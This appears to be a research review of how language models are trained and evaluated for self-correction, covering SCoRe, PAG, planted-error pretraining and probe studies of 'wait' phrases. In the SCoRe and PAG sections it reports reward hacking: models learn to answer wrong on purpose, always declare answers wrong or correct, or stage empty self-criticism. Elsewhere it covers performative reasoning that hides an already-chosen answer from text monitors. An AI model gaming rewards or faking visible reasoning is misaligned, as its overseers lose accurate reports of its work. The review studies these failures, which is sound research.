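Two models can receive the same reward even if only one of them revises its answers. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 problems right at first, then corrects 20 wrong answers without changing any right ones to wrong. Another gets 70 right at first and repeats every answer. Both finish with 70 right, so the first model gets no extra reward for revising.

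Repeating the first answer is probably also easier to learn than correcting it. Before training, revising lowered Gemini's score by 11.2 points, and the model could recover those points by copying its first answers, without getting any better at finding errors. Once a model rarely changes its answers, it makes few successful corrections for RL to reinforce.

### SCoRe's two stages

Stage I trains the second attempt while holding the first one still. The objective is

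$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_2 - \beta_2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $r_2$ is the reward for the second answer and the $D_{\text{KL}}$ term measures how far the model's first attempts have drifted from those of the original model. For maths, the weight on this penalty was ten times the weight on the general penalty for drift. The model therefore can't earn much by improving its first answer, and copying that answer would leave its accuracy near the original 52.6%. To do better, it has to write second attempts that repair some of the first ones.

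Stage II trains both attempts. The first earns $r_1$, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second earns its own reward plus a bonus for progress:

$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, which gives these rewards, before any penalty for drift:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for first attempt | Reward for second attempt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
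| right | right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| wrong | right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| right | wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, the reward for a right second answer is 11 higher than for a wrong one, rather than 1 higher, whether the first answer was right or wrong. On average, the bonus therefore makes the second attempt count eleven times as much in training, and it gives correcting a wrong answer the same weight as keeping a right one.

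The last column shows a danger. A model trained on the sum would do best by getting the answer wrong on purpose and then correcting it, which earns 11, while being right twice earns 2. SCoRe avoids this by reinforcing the first attempt only with that attempt's own reward. If the first attempt also received a share γ of the second attempt's reward, its total would be

$$r_1 + \gamma\,[\,r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)\,] = (1 - \gamma\alpha)\,r_1 + \gamma(1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

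For a given second answer, getting the first answer wrong would increase the total reward whenever γα was greater than 1. SCoRe sets γ to zero. When the researchers tried a γ of 0.8 with an α of 1, γα was below 1, and the model collapsed into repeating itself.

The accuracy of SCoRe's first answers on maths rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. A model that Kumar and colleagues trained with RL to answer only once reached 61.8%, so SCoRe can't have encouraged many early failures, if any.

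### Where SCoRe's gain came from

The researchers tested SCoRe on the same maths and HumanEval problems as the fine-tuned models. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Model and test | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, maths | 52.6% | 41.4% | 23 of 237 (9.7%) | 79 of 263 (30.0%) |
| The same, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 29 of 200 (14.5%) | 7 of 300 (2.3%) |
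| Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval | 53.7% | 56.7% | 13 of 76 (17.1%) | 8 of 88 (9.1%) |
| The same, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 25 of 78 (32.1%) | 5 of 86 (5.8%) |

Revision lowered accuracy on maths by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. The paper's headline figure, a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, is the difference between those two changes.

Nearly all of the 15.6-point gain came from keeping right answers. SCoRe changed 72 fewer right answers to wrong ones than the original model did, but corrected only six more wrong answers. The share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 9.7% to 14.5%, which could be due to chance. However, SCoRe's remaining errors were probably harder, which would hide some improvement in its ability to correct them.

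The original model's large loss also depended on the prompt, which said that there might be an error "because of lack of understanding of the question". With the Self-Refine prompts, the same model lost only one point. Compared with that smaller loss, the improvement would have been 5.4 points.

On HumanEval, most of the improvement did come from repairs. The recovery rate nearly doubled, and this is unlikely to be because the remaining errors were easier to fix, since first attempts were no better than before. In one case, the model had to write a program that counts the even and odd digits of a number. Its first program failed on negative numbers because it treated the minus sign as a digit, and its second removed the sign first. The model was told to output only the final program, so it made the repair without announcing it.

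A developer choosing a training method would want to compare SCoRe with the model trained to answer once. That model scored 61.8% with a single answer and dropped to 59.4% when it had to revise. SCoRe scored 64.4% after revising, 2.6 points above the single answer, but it had to write two answers to get there.

Revising can be a better use of computation than writing more solutions. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions to each problem improved the accuracy of SCoRe's model by 7.4 points. Writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting improved it by 10.5 points.

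Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without Stage I, the gain from revision on maths fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6. These differences amount to about ten problems, so they are weak evidence that both parts are needed. In Gemma 2 2B, a smaller open model, Stage II mostly improved the first answer. Before Stage II, a version trained for three attempts scored 16.6% on its first attempt and 23.2% on its third. After Stage II, it scored 23.0% on its first and 24.0% on its third.

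### Checking before revising

Google did not release SCoRe's code, so *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reimplements it and compares it with plain two-turn RL on open models. The paper also tests a new method, also called PAG, in which the model checks its answer, ends the check with "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong", and tries again only if it judged the answer wrong. The table shows accuracy before and after revision. The first two columns of results are for MATH-500 and the last is an average over four sets of maths problems.

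| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single answers | 61.6% → 62.4% | 32.4% → 32.4% | 34.7% → 35.5% |
| Plain two-turn RL | 62.1% → 64.0% | 33.3% → 35.4% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| SCoRe | 61.9% → 63.9% | 32.0% → 35.2% | 34.8% → 37.4% |
| PAG | 62.2% → 65.2% | 35.1% → 36.7% | 36.3% → 38.3% |

Plain two-turn RL did collapse, in that the small Qwen model soon changed few of its answers. But it still gained 1.9 points from revising, about the same as with SCoRe, so most of the few changes it made must have corrected wrong answers. The rate of change is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can revise. SCoRe's advantage over plain training was larger on the 7-billion-parameter model, and PAG scored highest on all three models, by one or two points.

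Jiang and colleagues don't report how many answers PAG repaired and spoiled, but the accuracy of its checks puts bounds on both numbers. The small Qwen model correctly classified 91.2% of its right answers and revised only those it judged wrong, so its harm rate was at most 8.8%. It also flagged 65.8% of its wrong answers. Given its net gain of 3.0 points, it repaired between about 8% of its wrong answers, if it spoiled no right ones, and about 22%, if it spoiled every right answer it flagged. Either way, it failed to fix most of the errors it had detected. For the larger Qwen model on MATH-500, the same calculation gives a harm rate of at most 5.8% and a recovery rate between 10% and 34%.

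These checks were much better than the untrained model's, but the size of the improvement is doubtful. Before training, the small model correctly labelled 52.9% of its right answers and 4.4% of its wrong ones. Both figures are so low that the model probably often failed to end with either of the required sentences.

PAG also shows that a reward can easily produce empty self-criticism. When the check received credit for the answer that followed it, the model learned to write "The answer is wrong" every time, because that earned it another attempt. When only the last output earned a reward, it learned to write "The answer is correct" every time. In a third variant, the first answer earned nothing for being right but shared the credit for an accurate check. The model began giving arbitrary first answers that it could safely call wrong and then improve. In a transcript, this would look like a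 model catching its own mistakes. SCoRe's separate rewards prevent this failure.

Training a model only to check answers can also help it solve problems. Jiang and colleagues found that this training improved both first and final answers, especially when the model checked its own latest attempts. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that such training made a model better at detecting and correcting errors as it reasoned. It suggests that the model started checking when it detected a possible error, and so avoided redundant or "fake" checks.

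### Repeating a wrong answer

Most reasoning models learn from RL on single answers, which may make them worse at trying something new. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B this way and then told it to try again after each wrong answer. On nearly 70% of the problems it failed five times in a row, it gave the same answer all five times. They also compared released models before and after RL. The share of new answers fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, and from 38.0% to 15.4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

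Their explanation is that RL concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. If a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and ignores the feedback, it will give that answer five times in a row in 59% of cases. The 70% figure covers only problems the model never solved, so it leaves out the right answers that the same tendency to repeat answers would preserve.

Liu and colleagues put the "try again" message into training to encourage new attempts. The reward for a right answer halved with each extra attempt in one version, and a penalty discouraged repetition. Qwen2.5-3B then solved 88.5% of maths problems within five attempts, compared with 79.7% after RL on single answers. But Llama 3.2 3B, trained on maths in the same way, scored 39.8% on HotpotQA, while the version trained on single answers scored 44.5%.

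These scores can't be turned into recovery rates, because they combine problems solved at the first attempt with those solved later. There is also no harm rate, because the episode stops once the model gives a right answer, as it did in the early experiments with answer keys. A model trained this way has learned what to do after a wrong answer, but hasn't had to work out for itself whether an answer is wrong.

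*Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar set-up but gives the full reward for a right answer on any attempt, so that the model can explore early on without losing reward if a later attempt succeeds. The halving reward, by contrast, penalizes early failures.

RL also seems to require that the model already have some ability to build on. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gave models wrong solutions to 100 problems from each of two maths tests and asked for corrections in Korean. RL on models that reasoned poorly in Korean did not teach them to self-correct or improve their reasoning in that language. This correction test gives no harm rate either.

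Some of the clearest gains in recovery come from agents, models that act in steps and see the result of each one. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) forced a wrong action on Qwen3-4B and let it continue. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate after the forced error from 38.6% to 51.3% in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid safely, and from 22.9% to 38.5% on programming tasks.

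The same training did not improve ordinary steps. When both versions acted from the same position, the trained one chose better in only 46.8% of programming cases and 42.8% of FrozenLake cases. Zhu and colleagues warn that this is risky where actions can't be undone. The agents received feedback from their environment, so their recoveries are not intrinsic self-correction.

### Small models that teach themselves

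*Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina, 2025) adapts STaR to factual questions, repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful corrections. In one version, each round starts from the latest model's own first answers, so the training stays close to the mistakes the model currently makes.

The cleanest result comes from a version in which the first answers never changed. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini got 29.4% of these right, and its revised answers reached 37.4% in the best round. It must therefore have corrected at least 11% of its wrong answers, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues don't report how many right answers it made wrong. Much of this ability may predate the training, because versions that generally got worse over the rounds still peaked at about 35%. The scoring also counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer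 anywhere, so a revision that mentions more possibilities is more likely to count.

When the first answers came from the latest model, they improved too, although training applied only to the corrections. Phi-3-mini's best first answers reached 39.2% and its best corrections 39.4%, so revision added almost nothing. Qwen2.5-1.5B's best corrections did not clearly beat its best first answers in any version. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains models to write the code behind a chart, found the same effect. Its first stage applies RL only to second attempts that revise a shared first attempt, but the first attempts also improved.

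### Mistakes in the pretraining data

All of these methods start with a pretrained model. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead put the mistakes in the pretraining data. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems in which quantities depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. The models typically make the mistake of starting to calculate a quantity before they have worked out everything it depends on.

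The researchers inserted such mistakes into the example solutions. At each step, with a set probability, the solution included a quantity that couldn't be calculated yet, followed by a signal to go back, and then continued correctly. Models trained on these solutions saw the same number of tokens as models trained on error-free ones, so they saw fewer problems.

The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On problems needing 23, the model trained on data without errors scored 78%, while the model trained with errors inserted at a probability of one half scored 94%. Excluding the errors from the training loss made little difference. The models did not learn to make many mistakes, because an error could take many forms and a correct continuation was still the most likely at most steps.

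Error detection alone raised scores much less. Ye and colleagues found that when a model trained only on correct solutions made a mistake, the error was often detectable in its internal states as soon as it had named the wrong quantity. They used a detector for this signal to make the model go back and sample the step again, which raised its score from 78% to 80%. The detector was 99% accurate overall but caught only about 60% of the model's mistakes. Even a perfect detector, with up to ten retries per solution, raised the score only to 85%.

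The study doesn't report recovery and harm rates, so some of the improvement may have come from better steps in the first place. When the insertion probability was 0.2, the trained models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Going back that often could account for the gain at that setting, but only if it usually saved a solution that would otherwise have failed.

Training on Wu and colleagues' planted errors helped much less, possibly in part because the errors were of a different kind. In these word problems, the model only has to notice, before calculating anything, that a quantity isn't ready and pick another. The arithmetic is also deliberately easy. By contrast, a model that has got a multiplication wrong has to redo the step it failed. The planted mistakes in the word problems also matched the models' main weakness. Even "fake" mistakes, made by naming a random later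 step too early, worked nearly as well, and they gave the model practice at the same check.

The stage and extent of training matter too. The fuller version of the study, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), took models pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned them on solutions with corrections. It used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. Two of these models averaged 92.0% and 90.5% across all the tests, compared with 91.8% for the original. Training all the parameters on the same kind of data did work, although the model then saw twice as many tokens in total. Ye and colleagues conclude that corrections should be included in pretraining, not left to fine-tuning. SCoRe's results on HumanEval suggest that this advice is too broad, at least for models whose pretraining included ordinary text and code.

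## Do the reflective phrases play any part in reaching the answer?

A model that writes "wait" and then fixes its answer might have fixed it without the word. Researchers can't tell from the final answers, so they have also read models' internal activity, altered individual steps of their reasoning, and added or removed the phrases. Reading internal activity can show that a model already favoured an answer before it wrote "wait", but showing that the answer depended on the word requires changing the text or the activity.

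### Reading an answer before the model states it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested how early in a trace they could predict a model's final answer. They used DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science problems. They made each prediction from an unfinished trace, in three ways:

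- A probe, which is a small classifier, read the model's internal activity. Probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance, so the researchers used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and combines them all.
- Forced answering cut the trace off and made the model choose an option at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text. It either named the option the model had settled on or replied that it couldn't tell.

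On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, well before the monitor could identify an option. Boppana and colleagues call this reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer it already favours. When DeepSeek-R1 answered GPQA questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, so the model probably needed the reasoning.

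Two of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces show the difference between performed self-correction and functional revision. In one, the model wrote that it needed to recall the meaning of "New World Order" and went through all four options three times, while the probe gave the same option over 90% probability throughout. In the other, on a question about Python 3, the probe gave the highest probability to the answer that follows Python 2 rules until step 38, when the model noticed the version number and both the text and the probe switched.

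The probe predicts the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, so the rest of the trace may still be useful after the probe becomes confident. In the ticket problem, for example, checking £87 may be worthwhile even if the model already strongly favours it. Boppana and colleagues measured how much the later text contributed by stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident. On MMLU, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy, which suggests that most but not all of the later text was unnecessary on these questions.

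### Reconsideration in confident traces

The monitor labelled inflection points, Boppana and colleagues' term for steps where the model reconsiders, backtracks or has a sudden realisation. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. The table compares these traces with the other 307 to show whether the model still wrote "wait" when the probe was confident.

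| Inflection points per step | Confident throughout | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

Confident traces have 2 inflection points per 100 steps, and the others have 4.5. The paper's abstract makes a much stronger claim, that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. If traces in the two groups were equally long, about a quarter of inflection points would be in confident traces, and the share would be smaller if those traces were shorter. The comparison group also isn't limited to traces with large shifts, because a single dip below 90% was enough to put a trace in it.

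The difference is still evidence that reconsideration accompanies uncertainty. It doesn't show that reconsidering resolves the uncertainty, because a hard question could both lower the probe's confidence and prompt more "waits". D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's comparison of traces with and without a change of plan had the same problem.

Timing could help separate these explanations. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of 20% in the probability of the leading answer and checked whether inflection points occurred within ten steps of them. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as in stretches without one, which suggests that the change came before the words. They found no such pattern on GPQA. In gpt-oss-120b, inflection points tended to come before the jumps. The results also changed substantially with the length of the window and the size of the jump,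 so they don't establish whether the words or the changes usually come first.

### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

A more direct approach is to damage a check and see whether the model still gives the same answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in one step of a trace and made the model answer immediately after it. They repeated this with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered as well. Their True-Thinking Score averages the effect of the step in the two situations:

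$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\,|p_{1,1}-p_{1,0}| + |p_{0,1}-p_{0,0}|\,\big)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives the same answer it gave after its full, unaltered trace. The first subscript is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered, and the second is the same for the step under test. The first difference measures whether the answer depends on the step when the earlier steps are intact. The second measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps are altered.

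Suppose a model has worked out £87 and adds the check "84 + 3 = 87". If the working before the check is sound, damaging the check might lower the probability of £87 only from 0.99 to 0.97. If the earlier working is damaged, damaging the check as well might lower the probability from 0.45 to 0.05. The score would be the average of the two drops, 0.02 and 0.40, which is 0.21. The score can therefore reflect the effect of a check that only confirms the answer, which a count of changed answers would leave out. If damaging the check changed neither probability, the score would be zero.

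Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less decorative. On competition maths problems, these made up nearly 60% of the steps in traces from Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in those from Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% in those from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Most of the decorative steps were ordinary intermediate calculations and only some were self-checks, so these percentages don't show what share of self-checks are decorative.

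The scores do seem to measure something real. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron 3 Super's traces, the model kept most of its accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. They also fine-tuned the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano on 300 traces shortened in this way. Its average reasoning on the maths test fell from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one third.)

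A low score doesn't always mean that a step is useless. The model has to answer straight away, so an early calculation in a long problem may score near zero because the model can't reach the answer yet in any of the four conditions. Later steps may still depend on that calculation. The method also changes numbers, so it tests the content of a check. It can't measure the effect of the "wait" that introduces the check, since any such effect would come through the text that follows.

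Zhao and colleagues also tried to make models use checks that they had ignored. They gave models faulty working followed by a correct self-check, and selected cases where the check scored as decorative and the answer was wrong. They then pushed the model's internal activity at the check towards the activity typical of high-scoring steps. At best, this corrected about 51% of the answers.

Part of that recovery may have come from disturbing the model rather than from getting it to engage with the check. In a related test, where a damaged step had misled the model, random alterations of the same size corrected between 21% and 77% of wrong answers, depending on the model and the problems.

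### Steps chosen because the answer stayed still

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, report what looks like stronger evidence of empty reasoning. They tracked nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks with the logit lens, a technique that converts a model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They counted a model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the text had already stated that answer. The two matched on 61.9% of steps. Of the 168,302 mismatches, 58% were "confabulated steps", where the probability of the correct answer barely moved from one step to the next.

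To test whether such steps might be real checks, they examined 1,704 of them from 314 traces. The model's favoured answer did not change during any of these steps. They call this the key finding, because real verification should sometimes lead to a revision.

However, the selection rule almost guarantees this result. A step counted as confabulated only if the probability of the correct answer moved by less than 0.02. A step at which the model revised its answer would normally move that probability much further and so be excluded. The average probability was 0.851, and a change of under 0.02 from that level can't put another answer ahead. A sound check of a right answer would also leave the probability nearly unchanged, so the sample can't be used to tell useful checks from empty ones.

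Their experiments on the text are more informative. When they replaced the text of confabulated steps that showed no other kind of mismatch, final accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. This is good evidence that the answer rarely depended on the content of those confabulated steps. In another test, cutting traces off at confabulated steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting them off at random steps. This is weaker evidence, because confabulated steps tend to come when the model already favours the right answer.

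Results on ProsQA, a planning test, also give reason to doubt that the logit lens measures commitment. The lens often showed a high probability for the correct answer near the start of the trace. Yet the models got almost none of these problems right when they had to answer without reasoning, and more than 94% right when they could reason. A model that had settled on the answer by the first step should have been able to give it directly.

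### Does "wait" respond to errors?

In Kou and colleagues' planted-error test, the hit rate, *H*, is how often a reflective marker follows an inserted error, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is how often one follows a sound step. Two measures from signal detection theory summarise the results:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity, *d′*, is 0 if the marker appears equally often after errors and sound steps, and rises as the marker becomes a better sign of an error. The criterion, *c*, is lower when the marker appears more often after both kinds of step.

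The table shows the results for "wait" in OLMo-3 7B, before and after the developers' RL run from the base model.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after a sound step | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.46 | 0.01 |

RL made the word a better signal of errors, although it also made false alarms more common. Kou and colleagues had instead predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as RL made it more frequent.

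How likely a "wait" is to follow an error also depends on how common errors are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps contain an error. At the rates in the table, the trained model would write "wait" after 74 of the faulty steps and 229 of the sound ones. About 24% of its "waits" would follow an error, compared with 21% for the base model, so the word would be a better sign of an error after training but still usually a false alarm.

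The test used only arithmetic errors and didn't measure whether the model corrected them. Models don't always correct an error after flagging it. Wu and colleagues' models, for example, often flagged a mistake and then repeated it.

### Adding the words

If the phrases help to produce better answers, adding them should raise accuracy. Tsui's added "Wait" raised accuracy when every reply contained an error, but a useful prompt also has to leave correct answers unchanged. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested this with their smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. After it answered, they queried it again with the same settings and an added message: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The recovery and harm rates below are calculated from their counts.

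| Task | First pass | Second pass | Repaired | Spoiled | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.2% | 40.6% | 50,574 | 23,500 | 23% | 23% |
| Crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 5,380 | 5,004 | 7% | 62% |

Accuracy on maths rose by 8.41 percentage points. The model corrected wrong answers at about the same rate as it changed right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy rose only because it started with more wrong answers than right ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 60% accuracy would lose about 4 points. On crosswords, the model lost most of its right answers, much as if it had started over. Its accuracy on Rush Hour, the sliding-vehicle puzzle, stayed close to zero.

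The added message seems to have contributed to the gain in maths, which resampling alone would not explain. A fresh attempt at the same prompt would have the same average accuracy as the first, so it would correct about as many answers as it spoiled. The first pass therefore serves as a control for resampling. The second pass, which included the added message, corrected twice as many answers as it spoiled.

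That still doesn't show that "wait" is the cause. The message also included an instruction to think step by step, which could help by itself. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried different wordings, but these were also instructions to reconsider. To isolate the effect of the reflective wording, they would need a second pass with a neutral instruction of similar length.

The added message helped more when the model had been uncertain in its first attempt, as measured by how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens. The model's own changes of plan showed no such benefit, and even in the most uncertain fifth of maths traces, those with a change of plan were 7.4 points less accurate than the rest. The two results are compatible because the added message came after a complete attempt, whereas the model's own changes often come in the middle of an attempt that is already failing.

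In a smaller test with 40 problems per benchmark, Li and colleagues added "Wait, let me verify each step" after each model's reasoning and let the model continue. The average gain ranged from 0.7 points for Gemma 3 27B to 20.0 for Qwen 3.5 9B. A majority vote over three responses gave no such improvement on average.

Some of these gains are probably not corrections. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0% to 40% on GPQA, where random guessing among the four options would score about 25%. The score of zero suggests that its first responses often contained no answer the scoring program could read, and that the extra pass let it supply one. On a logic test where Llama already scored 87.5%, the same words lowered its accuracy to 65.0%.

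### Taking the words away

Removing the phrases tests whether a model needs them. Kou and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which RL-trained models lost little accuracy when reflective markers were suppressed. Kou and colleagues' own seeded model is consistent with this result. It stopped writing "wait" altogether during RL while its accuracy rose.

These results suggest that models can often reach the answer without these particular words, but they are weaker evidence that models can reach it without checking. A model that can't write "wait" may write "however" instead, or redo the calculation without announcing it, as some of the models that Zeng and colleagues trained did.

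Other researchers test whole sentences. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) looks for the sentences in a trace that most affect the final answer. Boppana and colleagues warn that methods that repeatedly regenerate text can require too much compute for very large models with long traces.

### The internal features behind a restart

If an internal process makes a model announce an error, researchers should be able to weaken that process. McKenzie and colleagues tried this in Llama-3.3-70B, which sometimes restarted with words such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" after they pushed it off topic. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

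The researchers looked for features involved in noticing irrelevant text by comparing answers paired with the right question to the same answers paired with the wrong one. They found 26 features whose activity differed between the two, then set all 26 to zero while again pushing the model off topic.

| | Features left alone | Features set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a restart | 7.4% | 5.5% |
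| Responses with a restart that improved the answer | 3.8% | 2.8% |

Setting random features to zero didn't reduce these successful restarts, which supports a specific role for the 26 features. Setting the 26 to zero also reduced the rate of successful restarts on 20 new questions, by 30% to 45%. About half of the restarts improved the answer with or without the features, so the features seem to affect whether the model restarts but have little effect on how well it then does. Three-quarters of the restarts still happened without them, so they can't be the whole mechanism.

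Reading off-topic text was enough to prompt a restart, so the restarts don't require the model to detect interference with its own activity. When McKenzie and colleagues gave off-topic text to an unaltered copy of the model as the start of its reply, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the altered model in a matched comparison.

They also tested whether the corrected text helped the model stay on topic afterwards. In 447 cases, they let the altered model continue from different starting points and scored the relevance of what it wrote. The continuations scored 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text of equal length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction therefore helped more than other relevant text did.

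That comparison probably makes the correction look more effective than it is. By the paper's definition, the restart had improved the answer in all of these cases, so the comparison included only corrections that worked. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of announcing a mistake from the effect of the better explanation that followed. In all of these tests, the fault was a drift off topic that the experimenters had caused, which may be easier to notice than a wrong step in a calculation.

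### Task difficulty, model and checkpoint

Reflective phrases have the most opportunity to affect the answer when the model hasn't yet settled on one, which depends partly on the difficulty of the task. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over a trace. A gap near zero means that the text kept pace with the model's internal activity. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. On MMLU, whose questions are easier, the probe could usually predict the final answer from early in the trace, so later text of any kind had less chance to change it.

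The gap depends on the model as well as on the difficulty of the questions. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so even on GPQA's hard questions, the model's text lagged much further behind its internal activity than DeepSeek-R1's did.

Model size also matters, because a small model may need to reason through a question that a large model can answer from memory. Boppana and colleagues also used MMLU to test smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The probe was accurate almost from the start of the trace in the full model, but in the distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. Results from large models on easy questions are therefore a poor guide to what the same phrases do in small models.

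Even within one model family, the meaning of the phrases can change between checkpoints. When RL started directly from OLMo-3's 7B base model, the sensitivity of reflective markers as a group rose from 0.57 to 1.09. When RL followed fine-tuning on reasoning traces, it rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7B model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32B model. Anyone who wants to treat "wait" as a sign of an error would need to repeat the test on the exact model version whose output they are reading.

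## What can an evaluation mistake for self-correction?

Suppose a model solves the ticket problem correctly and ends its reply with "so they come to £87 in all", but the scoring program marks the reply wrong because it only accepts a number written after four hash marks. When asked to look again, the model writes the same number in the required form. The evaluation counts this as a corrected error, so measured accuracy rises even though the answer hasn't changed.

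### Answers that became readable

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how much of the effect of revision comes from cases like this. Their main experiment covered 29 combinations of model, task and prompt, using models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters that revised their answers with no new information. They split the change in accuracy into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} + \Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

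The content part is repairs minus spoiled answers, counting only problems where the program could read both answers. The recovered part is the share of problems with an unreadable first answer and a right second one. The lost part, which is negative, covers right answers that became unreadable. All figures in the table are percentage points. (TriviaQA consists of short factual questions.)

| Model and test | Total change | Content | Recovered | Lost |
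|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0 | +10.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0 | +4.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0 |

Almost none of the gain on MMLU came from changing a readable answer, but revision did improve readable answers on TriviaQA. The two smallest models changed their readable answers much more often than the larger ones did, usually for the worse.

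Some replies were unreadable because the early prompts showed a placeholder where the answer should go, and models sometimes copied it. The request to revise also invited a full new solution, which often ran out of tokens before it reached an answer. The researchers then gave a worked example of the format, asked for shorter revisions and raised the token limits. The resulting changes in readability account for two reversals in the measured effect of revision. Revision had lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on GSM8K by 6.8 points, but after the changes it raised the score by 1.0 point. For Qwen3.5-2B on MMLU, a 5.3-point loss became an 8.0-point gain.

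A reply that becomes readable could also contain a new answer, so the split alone can't show that the model's answer stayed the same. To test this, Chen, Qu and Wang kept the text of both replies fixed and added a phrase such as "Final answer (a single letter):" to each. They let the model continue only with a valid letter, or with digits on GSM8K, which made every answer readable. Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. Where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, the procedure removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content part. (The paper says there were eight such cases, but its table has six, and 71% is the median of those six.)

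The remaining 5.3 points may include real corrections to answers that the program couldn't read. The added phrase may also have given the model another chance to answer. If the first reply stopped mid-calculation, the forced letter is partly a guess, and a second reply that completes the calculation gives a better answer without correcting a mistake.

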